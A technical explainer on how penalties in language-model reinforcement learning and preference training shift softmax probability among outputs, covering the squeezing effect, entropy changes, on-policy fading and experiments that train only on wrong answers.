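# How negative gradients on softmax policies redistribute probability without erasing upstream features

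## Softmax policies, penalties and internal features

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure draws the next token. Developers adjust this behavior after initial training, partly by making good outputs more probable and partly by penalizing bad ones. A penalty slightly changes the network's weights to lower the probability of an output. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability removed from that output goes to others. The network also uses the changed weights for many other purposes. The penalty may alter the internal computation that led to the bad output or leave it almost unchanged.

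*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a penalty with a math word problem. The model outputs "6" where a correct solution has "7", and an automatic checker gives the response a reward of −1. The training step lowers the score of "6" and raises the scores of the other candidates, including "7" and "2". Such penalties can produce much of the improvement from training. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models only by penalizing wrong responses, both became more accurate at mathematics.

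Suppose that after many such steps the model almost never outputs "6" at this point. The network may have stopped making the slip that led to "6", or it may still make it, while its last stage now turns the result into a different token. Both networks would give the same answer to this problem, and we could tell them apart only by examining their internal states.

### Logits, softmax and log-probability

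The score that the network gives to a token before any normalization is the token's logit. Write z(v) for the logit of token v. The softmax gives token a the probability

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Reinforcement learning uses the word policy for a rule that chooses actions, and a softmax policy is a policy in which each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, while raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against all the others by about 2.7.

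Training methods mostly work with the logarithm of the probability:

log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(v)).

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The softmax normalizer includes every logit in the vocabulary, so changing any one logit shifts the log-probability of every token.

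### Rewards, baselines and the sign of an update

A reward is a number that scores an output. It may come from an answer checker, as in the case above, or from a second network that imitates human judgments. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for learning from rewards, samples a response y to a prompt x and then changes the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the response, α is a small positive step size, and A is the advantage. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of the number in front of this term determines whether the weights move along that direction or against it. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more likely, and a negative one less likely.

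The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the model does on average. A common baseline is the mean reward over a batch of responses. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected value, provided that the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. This is because the average of ∇ log π over the model's own samples is Σ π · ∇ log π, which equals the gradient of Σ π. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero.

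The baseline also means that a response can be penalized without scoring badly. If responses to a prompt average 0.8 and one scores 0.6, its advantage is −0.2 and training lowers its probability. The sign of the advantage determines the direction of the update. From here on, "negative gradient" means any update that lowers the log-probability of a given output.

The gradient of log p(a) with respect to the logits is 1 − p(a) for the sampled token a and −p(v) for every other token v. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) explains that a negative advantage therefore pushes the sampled token's logit down and every other logit up, and that these pushes sum to zero. Suppose that in the word problem the model puts probability 0.50 on "6", 0.30 on "7", 0.15 on "2" and 0.05 on everything else together. If "6" is sampled with an advantage of −1, its logit is pushed by −0.50, that of "7" by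 +0.30 and that of "2" by +0.15, with the last +0.05 spread over the remaining tokens. Among the tokens that weren't sampled, the likelier ones get a larger upward push. A token's probability doesn't necessarily rise with its logit, though, because it also depends on all the other logits.

Two implementation details affect the size of these pushes. Zhu and colleagues write their loss with the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every entry of the gradient by p(a). The pushes keep the same directions, but an unlikely token receives a much weaker penalty than it would under REINFORCE. Their setup also gives every token in a response the same reward, so the sensible tokens before "6" are penalized too. This penalty is small wherever the model was nearly certain of the token, since 1 − p(a) is then close to zero.

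### Where negative gradients arise

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several updates on one batch of responses and weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. A token with a negative advantage receives a negative gradient until this ratio falls below a set limit, just under one, where the gradient for that token becomes zero.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are right and get a reward of +1, and two are wrong and get −1, each right response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

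Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), each step raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Gradient-ascent unlearning aims to remove the influence of a chosen body of text, the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as running ordinary next-token training backward on that text, in the hope of undoing what the original training did. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that nothing in the method limits how far the forget set's probability falls, and that continued updates may quickly damage the model's behavior on other text too.

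These methods also differ in where the penalized text comes from. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, or nearly so, and penalize responses the model has just produced, which tend to be fairly probable. DPO is usually off-policy, since its pairs come from a fixed dataset that people or other models wrote. Ren and Sutherland (2024) note in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the model often assigns such responses little probability. Unlearning also uses a fixed set of texts, but the model may assign those texts fairly high probability because it trained on them.

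### From tokens to logits in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each input token, called its embedding, and a stack of layers modifies these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Leaving normalization aside, the vector after the last layer equals the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing the layers out one after another.

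*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

After the last layer and a normalization step, that vector is the final hidden state, h. The output head, also called the unembedding or the classifier, is a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the whole model as softmax(W · φ), where φ stands for everything the earlier layers compute from the text. This notation separates the output head from the layers before it. A penalty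 on "6" can lower that token's logit by changing its row of W, the layers that produce h, or both.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that each attention head and each feed-forward part contributes directly to every logit, because the structure is additive and the output head is linear. Researchers can calculate each of these contributions separately. A component can also act indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

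### Features and the tools for finding them

The internal states of a network are long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is, roughly, a recognizable property that some pattern in those numbers represents, such as a passage being in French or a request being one the model will refuse. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for any human-interpretable property of the input that activations encode. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must predict the presence of a concept and also have a causal effect on the behavior that goes with it. The difference matters after a penalty, because a property might stay in the activations while losing its influence on the output. Below, "upstream feature" means a property that the layers before the output head represent and that later layers can use.

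Many features correspond, at least approximately, to directions in the residual stream. For a unit vector u in such a direction, the dot product of u with the activations measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of u to the activations shifts the model's behavior accordingly. Researchers have steered models toward and away from refusal by doing this. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works for steering may not be the only place where a model represents refusal. They also list features that no single direction describes well.

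A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer to predict a chosen property while the model stays frozen. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the probe to a thermometer inserted into a hidden layer. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the property can be decoded from that layer. In the word-problem case, a researcher could train a probe to recover an intermediate sum from a middle layer before and after the penalty, though success would not prove that the model uses the sum.

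Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not need a property chosen in advance. They also address the problem that a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. Many dictionary entries are easier to interpret than single units, but they are still only candidate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that good reconstruction is not enough and that a semantic label also needs a causal test.

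In activation patching, one such test, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs and copies an activation from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and position. If the second run's output moves toward the first's, the copied activation carries information that contributes to the difference. A related method, ablation, removes an activation or replaces it with a neutral value to test whether the behavior depends on it. Researchers can use these methods before and after a penalty to test whether an internal state that once led to "6" still affects the output, which a probe cannot show.

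### Two questions about a penalty

Published accounts differ in emphasis on where probability goes when training penalizes an output. Zhu and colleagues report that penalizing a model's own wrong answers shifts probability toward other plausible answers and keeps its outputs diverse. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses during off-policy DPO and found that all of them became less likely, including the preferred ones. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to whichever output was already the most likely. Both accounts start from the same softmax gradient. For a single step taken directly on the logits, the redistribution can be calculated exactly. Over a whole training run, the updates interact, and determining where the probability goes also requires measurement.

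The softmax formula describes only the last step of the computation, so we can infer much less from it about what happens to the features that produced the penalized output. If training changed the output head alone, the final hidden state for any given text would be unchanged, and every property decodable from it would remain so. The behavior would then be gated, meaning that it would be absent from the output while the features that produced it remained in place. Ordinary training also updates the earlier layers. How much their features change depends on how much of the gradient reaches those layers and on whether other outputs still rely on the same features.

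## Where the probability goes after one downward step

For a fixed prompt and partial response, the softmax formula determines where the lost probability goes after one step if the next-token logits are free, meaning that an update can change each one independently. A real network computes these logits from weights that it also uses in other contexts, so free logits are an idealization. The idealization is exact if the final hidden state h stays fixed and a step on this one token changes only the output head. Each logit then moves as a free logit would, with the step size multiplied by the squared length of h. Ren and Sutherland use this setting for their proofs.

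### The update on free logits

Let s be the sampled output, A its advantage and η the step size on the logits. A policy-gradient step moves the logits along the gradient of log p(s), scaled by ηA, so each logit changes by

Δz(i) = ηA · (1[i = s] − p(i)),

where 1[i = s] equals one for the sampled output and zero for all others. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same update for one decoding step of a language model. With A = −1, the logit of s falls by η(1 − p(s)), and the logit of every other output i rises by η · p(i).

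The next step is to convert changes in logits into changes in probability. For small changes, the softmax gives

Δp(i) = p(i) · (Δz(i) − Σ p(j)Δz(j)).

The sum is the average logit change, weighted by each output's probability. An output gains probability only if its logit change is greater than this average. *F-GRPO* (2026) sums this rule over groups of outputs and shows that a group can lose probability even when none of its own logits change.

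Under the update above, the average change is ηA · (p(s) − C), where C = Σ p(j)² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Substituting it gives, for every output i other than s,

Δp(i) = ηA · p(i) · (C − p(s) − p(i)),

and for the sampled output itself,

Δp(s) = ηA · p(s) · (1 − 2p(s) + C).

Both formulas are first-order approximations, with errors of order η². *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for the other outputs. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives both for a student model that learns from a teacher model's probabilities on the student's own text. C is the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples from the distribution are the same. It equals 1 when one output has all the probability, and 1/V when V outputs are equally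 likely.

The factor 1 − 2p(s) + C equals (1 − p(s))² plus the squared probabilities of all the other outputs. It cannot be negative, so a penalty always lowers the sampled output's probability. Zhang and colleagues also show that, for A = −1, the probability lost is between η · p(s)(1 − p(s))² and twice that amount. A single penalty therefore removes little probability from an output that the model almost never or almost always chooses.

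When A = −1, any output i other than s gains probability if p(i) is greater than C − p(s) and loses probability if p(i) is smaller.

### A worked example

Suppose each city name is one token, and a model completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" gives probability 0.60 to Sydney, 0.25 to Canberra (the correct answer), 0.10 to Melbourne and 0.05 to Perth. The collision probability is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.435. The table gives the first-order change in each probability when training penalizes one of the cities with A = −1. Entries are multiples of η, rounded to three decimals.

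| Penalized city | Sydney (0.60) | Canberra (0.25) | Melbourne (0.10) | Perth (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.141 | +0.104 | +0.027 | +0.011 |
| Canberra | +0.249 | −0.234 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| Melbourne | +0.159 | −0.021 | −0.124 | −0.014 |
| Perth | +0.129 | −0.034 | −0.029 | −0.067 |

A penalty on Melbourne lowers its logit by 0.90η and raises those of Sydney, Canberra and Perth by 0.60η, 0.25η and 0.05η. The average change, weighted by probability, is +0.335η. Only Sydney's logit rises by more than that, so only Sydney becomes more likely. Sydney, the most common wrong answer, gains 0.159η of probability. Melbourne loses less than that, and the rest comes from Perth and from Canberra, the correct answer.

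If training penalizes Sydney instead, every other city gains probability. Sydney has so much weight in the average that the fall in its logit makes the average logit change negative, at −0.165η. The other cities' logits all rise, so their changes are above the average.

The first-order approximation is accurate for small steps. With η = 0.1, a penalty on Melbourne raises Sydney's probability by 0.0155, compared with a predicted 0.0159. With η = 1, the approximation gives Melbourne a negative probability. The exact probabilities are 0.725 for Sydney, 0.213 for Canberra, 0.035 for Perth and 0.027 for Melbourne, and the same cities gain and lose as in the approximation.

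### What holds for steps of any size

The most likely output other than the penalized one always gains probability. The ratio of each output's new probability to its old one is exp(Δz(i)) divided by the weighted average of exp(Δz(j)) over all outputs. The penalized output's logit falls, and the most likely of the other outputs has the largest logit increase. Its exp(Δz(i)) is therefore above the average, so its ratio is greater than 1.

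The ratio between any two unpenalized outputs also follows an exact rule. The normalizer cancels, which leaves, for A = −1,

p′(i)/p′(j) = p(i)/p(j) · exp(η(p(i) − p(j))),

where p′ is the probability after the step. The ratio always moves in favor of the likelier output. The size of the movement doesn't depend on which third output training penalized. With η = 1, a penalty on either Melbourne or Perth raises the odds of Sydney over Canberra from 2.4 to about 3.4. Even a penalty on Sydney, which makes all the other cities more likely, widens the gaps between them. The odds of Canberra over Perth go from 5 to about 6.1.

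Less likely outputs can lose probability even when they aren't penalized. For example, penalizing Melbourne lowers the probabilities of Canberra and Perth. An output whose probability is at or below the threshold C − p(s) loses probability at any step size, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the average of the exponents. Larger steps can also lower the probability of outputs above the threshold. Penalizing Sydney with a very large step, η = 10, lowers Melbourne from 0.10 to 0.08, although a small step would have raised it, and Canberra rises to 0.89.

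### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland prove that a negative gradient on one output makes that output less likely and the most likely alternative more likely. They also say the lost probability goes largely to that alternative, which is a stronger claim than they prove. But their own analysis shows that the lost probability spreads evenly over the other outputs if all outputs start out equally likely.

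They add three trends:

- Likely outputs tend to gain, and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more peaked the distribution, the stronger the squeezing. When one output other than the penalized one has most of the probability, all the rest fall.
- The less likely the penalized output, the stronger the squeezing.

Ren and Sutherland caution that the trend for slightly uneven distributions may not be guaranteed, and their support for the trend for unlikely penalized outputs is partly experimental. For small steps, the threshold C − p(s) gives the conditions under which these trends hold. Suppose one output has probability 0.98 and training penalizes a very unlikely alternative. The threshold is then about 0.96, and only the dominant output can reach it.

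Within a single distribution, penalizing a less likely output makes the other outputs fall more, as Ren and Sutherland state, but it makes the top output rise less. They state that the top output rises more. Canberra loses more from a penalty on Perth than from one on Melbourne, while Sydney's gain shrinks as the penalized city becomes less likely, from 0.249η for Canberra to 0.159η for Melbourne and 0.129η for Perth. Sydney's gain relative to the penalized city's loss increases from 1.07 to 1.29 to 1.93, so a growing share of the gain comes from cities that training did not penalize.

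This is clearest when the penalized output has almost no probability to lose. If we add a fifth city to the example with a probability close to zero and penalize it, Sydney's probability rises by 0.099η, while Canberra's falls by 0.046η, Melbourne's by 0.034η and Perth's by 0.019η. The fifth city's log-probability falls by about 1.4η, but the city contributes almost nothing to Sydney's gain.

Ren and Sutherland show the same contrast in a small classifier with 50 classes, five input features and a step size of 0.5. When all the classes have probabilities near 0.02, a penalty on one spreads its probability evenly over the rest. They then use a more uneven distribution, with high probabilities on classes 5 to 11 and the highest on class 11. A penalty on class 11 moves probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and leaves the unlikely classes almost unchanged. A penalty on class 42, which starts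 at about 10⁻⁵, greatly increases the probability of class 11 and lowers all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern is stronger with 1,000 classes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduces similar redistribution in a classifier of this kind, so the effect does not require a language model or DPO.

### Squeezing and proportional redistribution

A simpler way to penalize an output would be to lower its logit by some amount δ and leave all the other logits alone. Every other output's probability would then become

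p′(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(s)(1 − exp(−δ))).

The denominator is less than one and is the same for every i, so the probabilities of all the other outputs would rise by the same percentage and the ratios between them would stay the same. This proportional redistribution makes every other output more likely, whereas squeezing can make some of them less likely.

An ordinary negative gradient contains such a step and adds another to it. The log-probability of s is z(s) minus the logarithm of the softmax normalizer. Moving against the gradient of z(s) lowers the penalized logit by η and changes no other. Moving against the gradient of the remaining term raises every logit, including that of s, by η · p(i). For small steps, the change in each unpenalized output is therefore the sum of two parts:

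- proportional redistribution, which adds η · p(i) · p(s);
- sharpening, which adds η · p(i) · (p(i) − C).

The sharpening part moves probability from outputs below C to those above it, and it is the same whichever output training penalizes. The proportional part shrinks as the penalized output becomes less likely. When training penalizes Melbourne, the proportional part adds 0.025η to Canberra and sharpening removes 0.046η, for a net loss of 0.021η. When training penalizes Sydney, the proportional part adds 0.150η to Canberra, far more than the 0.046η that sharpening removes.

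*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for the sharpening. An output's probability falls when its logit decreases or the normalizer increases. Raising the logit of the most likely output increases the normalizer fastest, so the gradient step raises that logit the most.

Some published explanations confuse the two effects. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, try to derive squeezing by lowering the penalized logit alone. They obtain the formula for proportional redistribution, in which the probability of every other output rises, but a sign error leads them to conclude that it falls. Lowering one logit shrinks the normalizer, which raises the other probabilities. Squeezing depends on increases in the other logits, which their derivation omits. The mistake affects their proof but leaves open whether squeezing occurs in their training runs.

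The two parts also explain why a reward can cancel the squeezing from a penalty. If training penalizes one output and rewards another in the same context with equal strength, the reward produces the sharpening term with the opposite sign, and the two terms cancel. Only the logits of the penalized and rewarded outputs change, so the remaining outputs keep their ratios to one another. Ren reports this cancellation for a single step and adds that in DPO the contexts match only up to the first token where the preferred and rejected responses differ.

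### Peak tokens, valley tokens and entropy

YSS and colleagues classify a sampled token as a peak if its probability is at least the collision probability C, and as a valley otherwise. C is also the average probability of a sampled token, so a peak is at least as likely as a typical sample. The most likely token is always a peak. Because C depends on the distribution, a token with probability 0.25 can be a peak in a flat distribution but is a valley in the Australian example, where only Sydney is a peak.

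Whether the penalized token s is a peak or a valley determines the sign of the threshold C − p(s). For a peak token, the threshold is zero or negative, so a small penalty raises the probability of every other output. For a valley token, the threshold is positive, and any output whose probability is below it becomes less likely. A nearly flat distribution may have no outputs below the threshold, but a language model's vocabulary usually contains many tokens with extremely low probabilities, and these become even less likely when training penalizes a valley token.

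Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. For A = −1, YSS and colleagues show that one small step changes the entropy by η · B, where

B = p(s) log p(s) − Σ p(i)² log p(i) + H · (p(s) − C).

B is provably negative for valley tokens, so penalizing one makes the distribution more concentrated. The proof holds the distribution fixed and treats B as a function of p(s) alone, with p(s) between 0 and C. When p(s) is 0, B equals the covariance between an output's probability and its negative log-probability, which cannot be positive because more likely outputs have smaller negative log-probabilities. When p(s) is C, B equals −C times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is never negative. B is also convex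 in p(s), so between these two points it lies below the straight line connecting them and cannot become positive.

Penalizing the most likely token raises entropy, except in a uniform distribution, where the first-order change is zero. In the Australian example, penalizing Sydney raises entropy by 0.165η, while penalizing Melbourne lowers it by 0.275η. Rewards have the reverse effect, so rewarding a low-probability token spreads the distribution out.

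Penalizing a peak token other than the most likely one can raise or lower entropy. YSS and colleagues give the example of three outputs with probabilities 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40. C is about 0.391, so the output at 0.40 is a peak. Penalizing it lowers its probability by 0.24η, of which 0.22η goes to the output at 0.46 and only 0.02η to the one at 0.14, so entropy falls slightly. YSS and colleagues consider such cases rare in practice.

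The average effect also depends on how often the model samples each token. If every sampled output received the same penalty, the average effect would be zero. Weighting each row of the table by the probability of the penalized city confirms this, because Sydney's loss in the 60% of samples where it is penalized offsets its gains in the other 40%. Squeezing on average therefore requires penalizing unlikely outputs more than in proportion to their probability. An off-policy dataset of unlikely responses can easily do this. On-policy training can too, if the likely outputs tend to be correct and the unlikely ones wrong.

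YSS and colleagues found that, in three models with three to four billion parameters, valley tokens appeared much less often than peak tokens on mathematics problems. Valley tokens also appeared in contexts with substantially higher entropy, where the model spread probability across several continuations.

### Penalizing probability instead of log-probability

Some analyses, including that of Zhu and colleagues, use a loss based on the probability p(s) instead of its logarithm. This multiplies every change in the logits by p(s), so penalizing s raises the logit of another output i by η · p(s) · p(i). *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the change in this form.

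The extra factor is the same for every logit, so the threshold doesn't move, and for small steps the same outputs gain probability and the same outputs lose it. A penalty on Perth would raise Sydney by 0.006η instead of 0.129η, and a penalty on a token with probability 10⁻⁵ would be 100,000 times weaker than under log-probability. Penalizing an unlikely output still causes the most squeezing relative to the probability that output loses, but the absolute effect nearly disappears. The strong effect that Ren and Sutherland describe for very unlikely outputs is therefore specific to objectives based on log-probability, such as DPO.

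GRPO's objective uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. At the first update on a batch, these probabilities are equal, so the step is the same as for log-probability. On later updates, the ratio makes the step somewhat larger or smaller. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the rise in another token's logit as proportional to p(s) · p(i), but this leaves out the ratio's constant denominator, which cancels p(s) at the first update.

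Whether a penalty raises or lowers entropy depends on which token it targets. According to Peng and colleagues, penalizing the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing lower-ranked tokens can squeeze probability toward the top. *Anchored Policy Optimization* concludes from the formula that negative feedback accelerates an irreversible collapse into low-entropy states. One step of algebra does not establish this, because a penalty on the most likely token raises entropy, and whether a change can be reversed depends on later updates.

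### Does the probability follow the model's prior?

Zhu and colleagues describe the shift toward plausible alternatives as "guided by the model's prior beliefs" and illustrate it with logits that rise in proportion to current probabilities. This proportionality holds for logits but not for probabilities, which would rise in proportion only if all the other logits changed by the same amount. Ren makes this distinction explicit in his thesis by applying the proportional split to values before normalization.

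In the word problem from Zhu and colleagues, the earlier probabilities were 0.50 for "6", 0.30 for "7" and 0.15 for "2". If the remaining 0.05 is spread thinly over many tokens, the collision probability is about 0.363, so "6" is a peak token. Penalizing "6" lowers its probability by 0.181η and raises that of every alternative. The correct token, "7", receives 72% of the lost probability, compared with 60% under proportional redistribution. The token "2" receives 24% instead of 30%, and the remaining tokens receive about 4% instead of 10%. Zhu and colleagues' description is roughly right here, although the most likely alternative receives more than its proportional share.

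Suppose the model samples "2" at the same point and then reaches a wrong answer. Penalizing "2", a valley token, lowers its probability by 0.159η. The incorrect "6" gains 0.144η and the correct "7" only 0.026η, while the rare tokens together lose 0.011η. Under proportional redistribution, "7" would have gained more than twice as much as it did, and the rare tokens would have gained too.

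## What repeated penalties do over a training run

The one-step formula gives the effect of a single penalty. Over a training run, the effect also depends on how many penalties an output receives, which differs greatly between on-policy and off-policy training.

### Why on-policy penalties fade

In on-policy training, an output receives a penalty only when the model samples it. The average change per step is therefore the one-step change times p(s), the probability of sampling the output. As the output becomes less likely, penalties on it become less frequent.

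Two outputs with free logits are enough to show how much this matters. One has probability p and gets an advantage of −1 whenever the model samples it. The other has probability 1 − p and always gets an advantage of zero. A single penalty lowers p by about 2η · p(1 − p)². If time t is the number of steps times the step size η, the average on-policy change is

dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)².

If training penalizes the output at every step, whether or not the model samples it, one factor of p disappears:

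dp/dt = −2p(1 − p)².

The table shows how long each version takes to lower p from 0.5.

| Probability reached | Time, on-policy | Time, penalty at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |

With η = 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps. Reaching 0.001 takes about 50,600 steps on-policy and about 400 when every step has a penalty. Both runs contain about 400 penalties, since each penalty has the same effect in both. On the remaining on-policy steps, the model samples the other output and nothing changes.

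With on-policy penalties, the probability is close to 1/(2t) after a long time t, and the gap between the two logits grows only with the logarithm of t. With a penalty at every step, the probability falls exponentially and the gap grows by almost 2 per unit of time. At t = 506, the gap is 6.9 with on-policy penalties and more than 1,000 with a penalty at every step.

The policy's expected reward in this example is −p and the best possible value is zero, so the gap between them is p, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With exact gradients, softmax policy gradient provably converges at the same rate for any finite number of outputs, with a constant that depends on the problem and the starting policy.

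GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which strengthens the penalties on rare errors, but small groups limit this effect. *F-GRPO* points out that a group produces no update when its responses are all right or all wrong. If 1% of responses to a prompt are wrong and each group has eight responses, about 92% of groups contain no error and so produce no update.

### Penalties that continue after an output has become rare

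With three or more outputs, constant penalties on one output can reshape the distribution over the others. The sharpening part of each update does not shrink as the penalized output becomes less likely, so it continues even after that output's probability is near zero.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.70 to Sydney and 0.30 to Canberra, and training penalizes a third city with almost no probability at every step. If q is Canberra's probability, then

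dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(1 − 2q).

Canberra falls to 0.01 by about t = 4.8 and to 0.001 by about t = 7.2. Sydney gets nearly all the probability, although training never rewarded Sydney or penalized Canberra. In an on-policy run, a third city with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would appear about once in 100,000 samples, and less often after each penalty, so the same sharpening would take an impractically long run.

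DPO falls between these two cases. It penalizes the rejected response whether or not the model still samples it, but the penalties weaken as the model learns to separate the pair. Ren and Sutherland show that the strength of each update is β(1 − a), where β is a constant and a, which starts at 0.5, measures the separation. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the strength falls to a fifth of its initial value only after the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. In a long response, this takes only a modest change per token, about 25% over 100 tokens.

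Ren and Sutherland followed this process in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time from two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and other text such as random sentences. None of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, but the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fell faster than those of the preferred ones, so the models learned to tell them apart.

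To find the missing probability, they took the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During earlier supervised training on the preferred responses, the log-probability of those responses had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90. The top token at a position can change during training, so the sum does not track a fixed text, but its rise shows that the predictions became much more concentrated, as expected from the squeezing effect.

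Squeezing may not have caused every fall, because penalizing one response also affects similar responses through the shared weights, which can lower the probability of correct answers.

Ren and Sutherland propose training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely, so the first penalties fall on probable outputs and cause less squeezing. In their runs, the probability of the other responses then declined more slowly, and the log-probability of the top tokens dropped at the start of DPO before rising again.

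They also used ChatGPT and Claude to compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained the usual way. Before DPO, the new model won 47% of comparisons according to each judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%. The extra training also exposed the model to twice as many responses, so the win rates do not isolate the benefit of reduced squeezing.

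### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested on-policy penalties in isolation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sampled eight responses to each problem. One version of each model learned only from correct responses, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong responses, with a reward of −1. They compared these with versions trained using PPO and GRPO, which learn from both correct and wrong responses.

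The main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on whether the model still produces a range of solutions. The table lists results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent, with Pass@1 before the slash and Pass@256 after it.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
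| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in Pass@1 without the loss in Pass@256 on MATH and AMC23. On AIME 2025, the apparent gain in Pass@256 amounts to only two more problems out of 30 than the base model solved, and one more than GRPO. On MATH, the penalized model's Pass@256 was the same as the base model's. The results support the view that penalties preserved the range of solutions, but they are weak evidence that penalties widened it.

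Training with penalties alone kept entropy on test problems close to the base model's level, while training with rewards alone quickly reduced it. Qwen3-4B trained with penalties alone reached a Pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training with rewards alone did not improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties stop by themselves once the model no longer makes a mistake, which is the fading described above. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. Their mixed version, Weighted-REINFORCE, gives correct responses a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. It avoided the decline and had a Pass@256 of 96.7% on MATH.

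The training loss uses the probability ratio, whereas the analysis uses the raw probability, so the first update on each batch lacks the extra factor of p. With that factor, the probability in the two-output example would take about 250,000 units of time to reach 0.001, instead of 506.

### Why rewards and penalties gave different results

The contrast between Zhu and colleagues' two versions is puzzling given their definitions. Training on correct responses maximizes their total probability, while training on wrong responses minimizes theirs. Because the two totals sum to one, the exact gradients are identical.

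The same holds for the balance between two correct answers, i and j. For free logits, the average change in log(p(i)/p(j)) per step is

η · P(wrong) · (p(i) − p(j)),

whether training rewards correct outputs or penalizes wrong ones. Here P(wrong) is the total probability of wrong outputs. The likelier correct answer therefore gains on the less likely one in both cases, and the shift slows as errors become rare. On average, penalties have no special tendency to protect minority solutions.

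The measured differences must come from details that the exact gradient leaves out. Real training uses a limited number of samples, makes several updates per batch and clips some of them. Rewarding every correct response without a baseline also keeps moving the weights on problems the model always solves, because individual samples still produce updates even though the average gradient is zero. Penalties stop on these problems because there are no wrong responses left to penalize.

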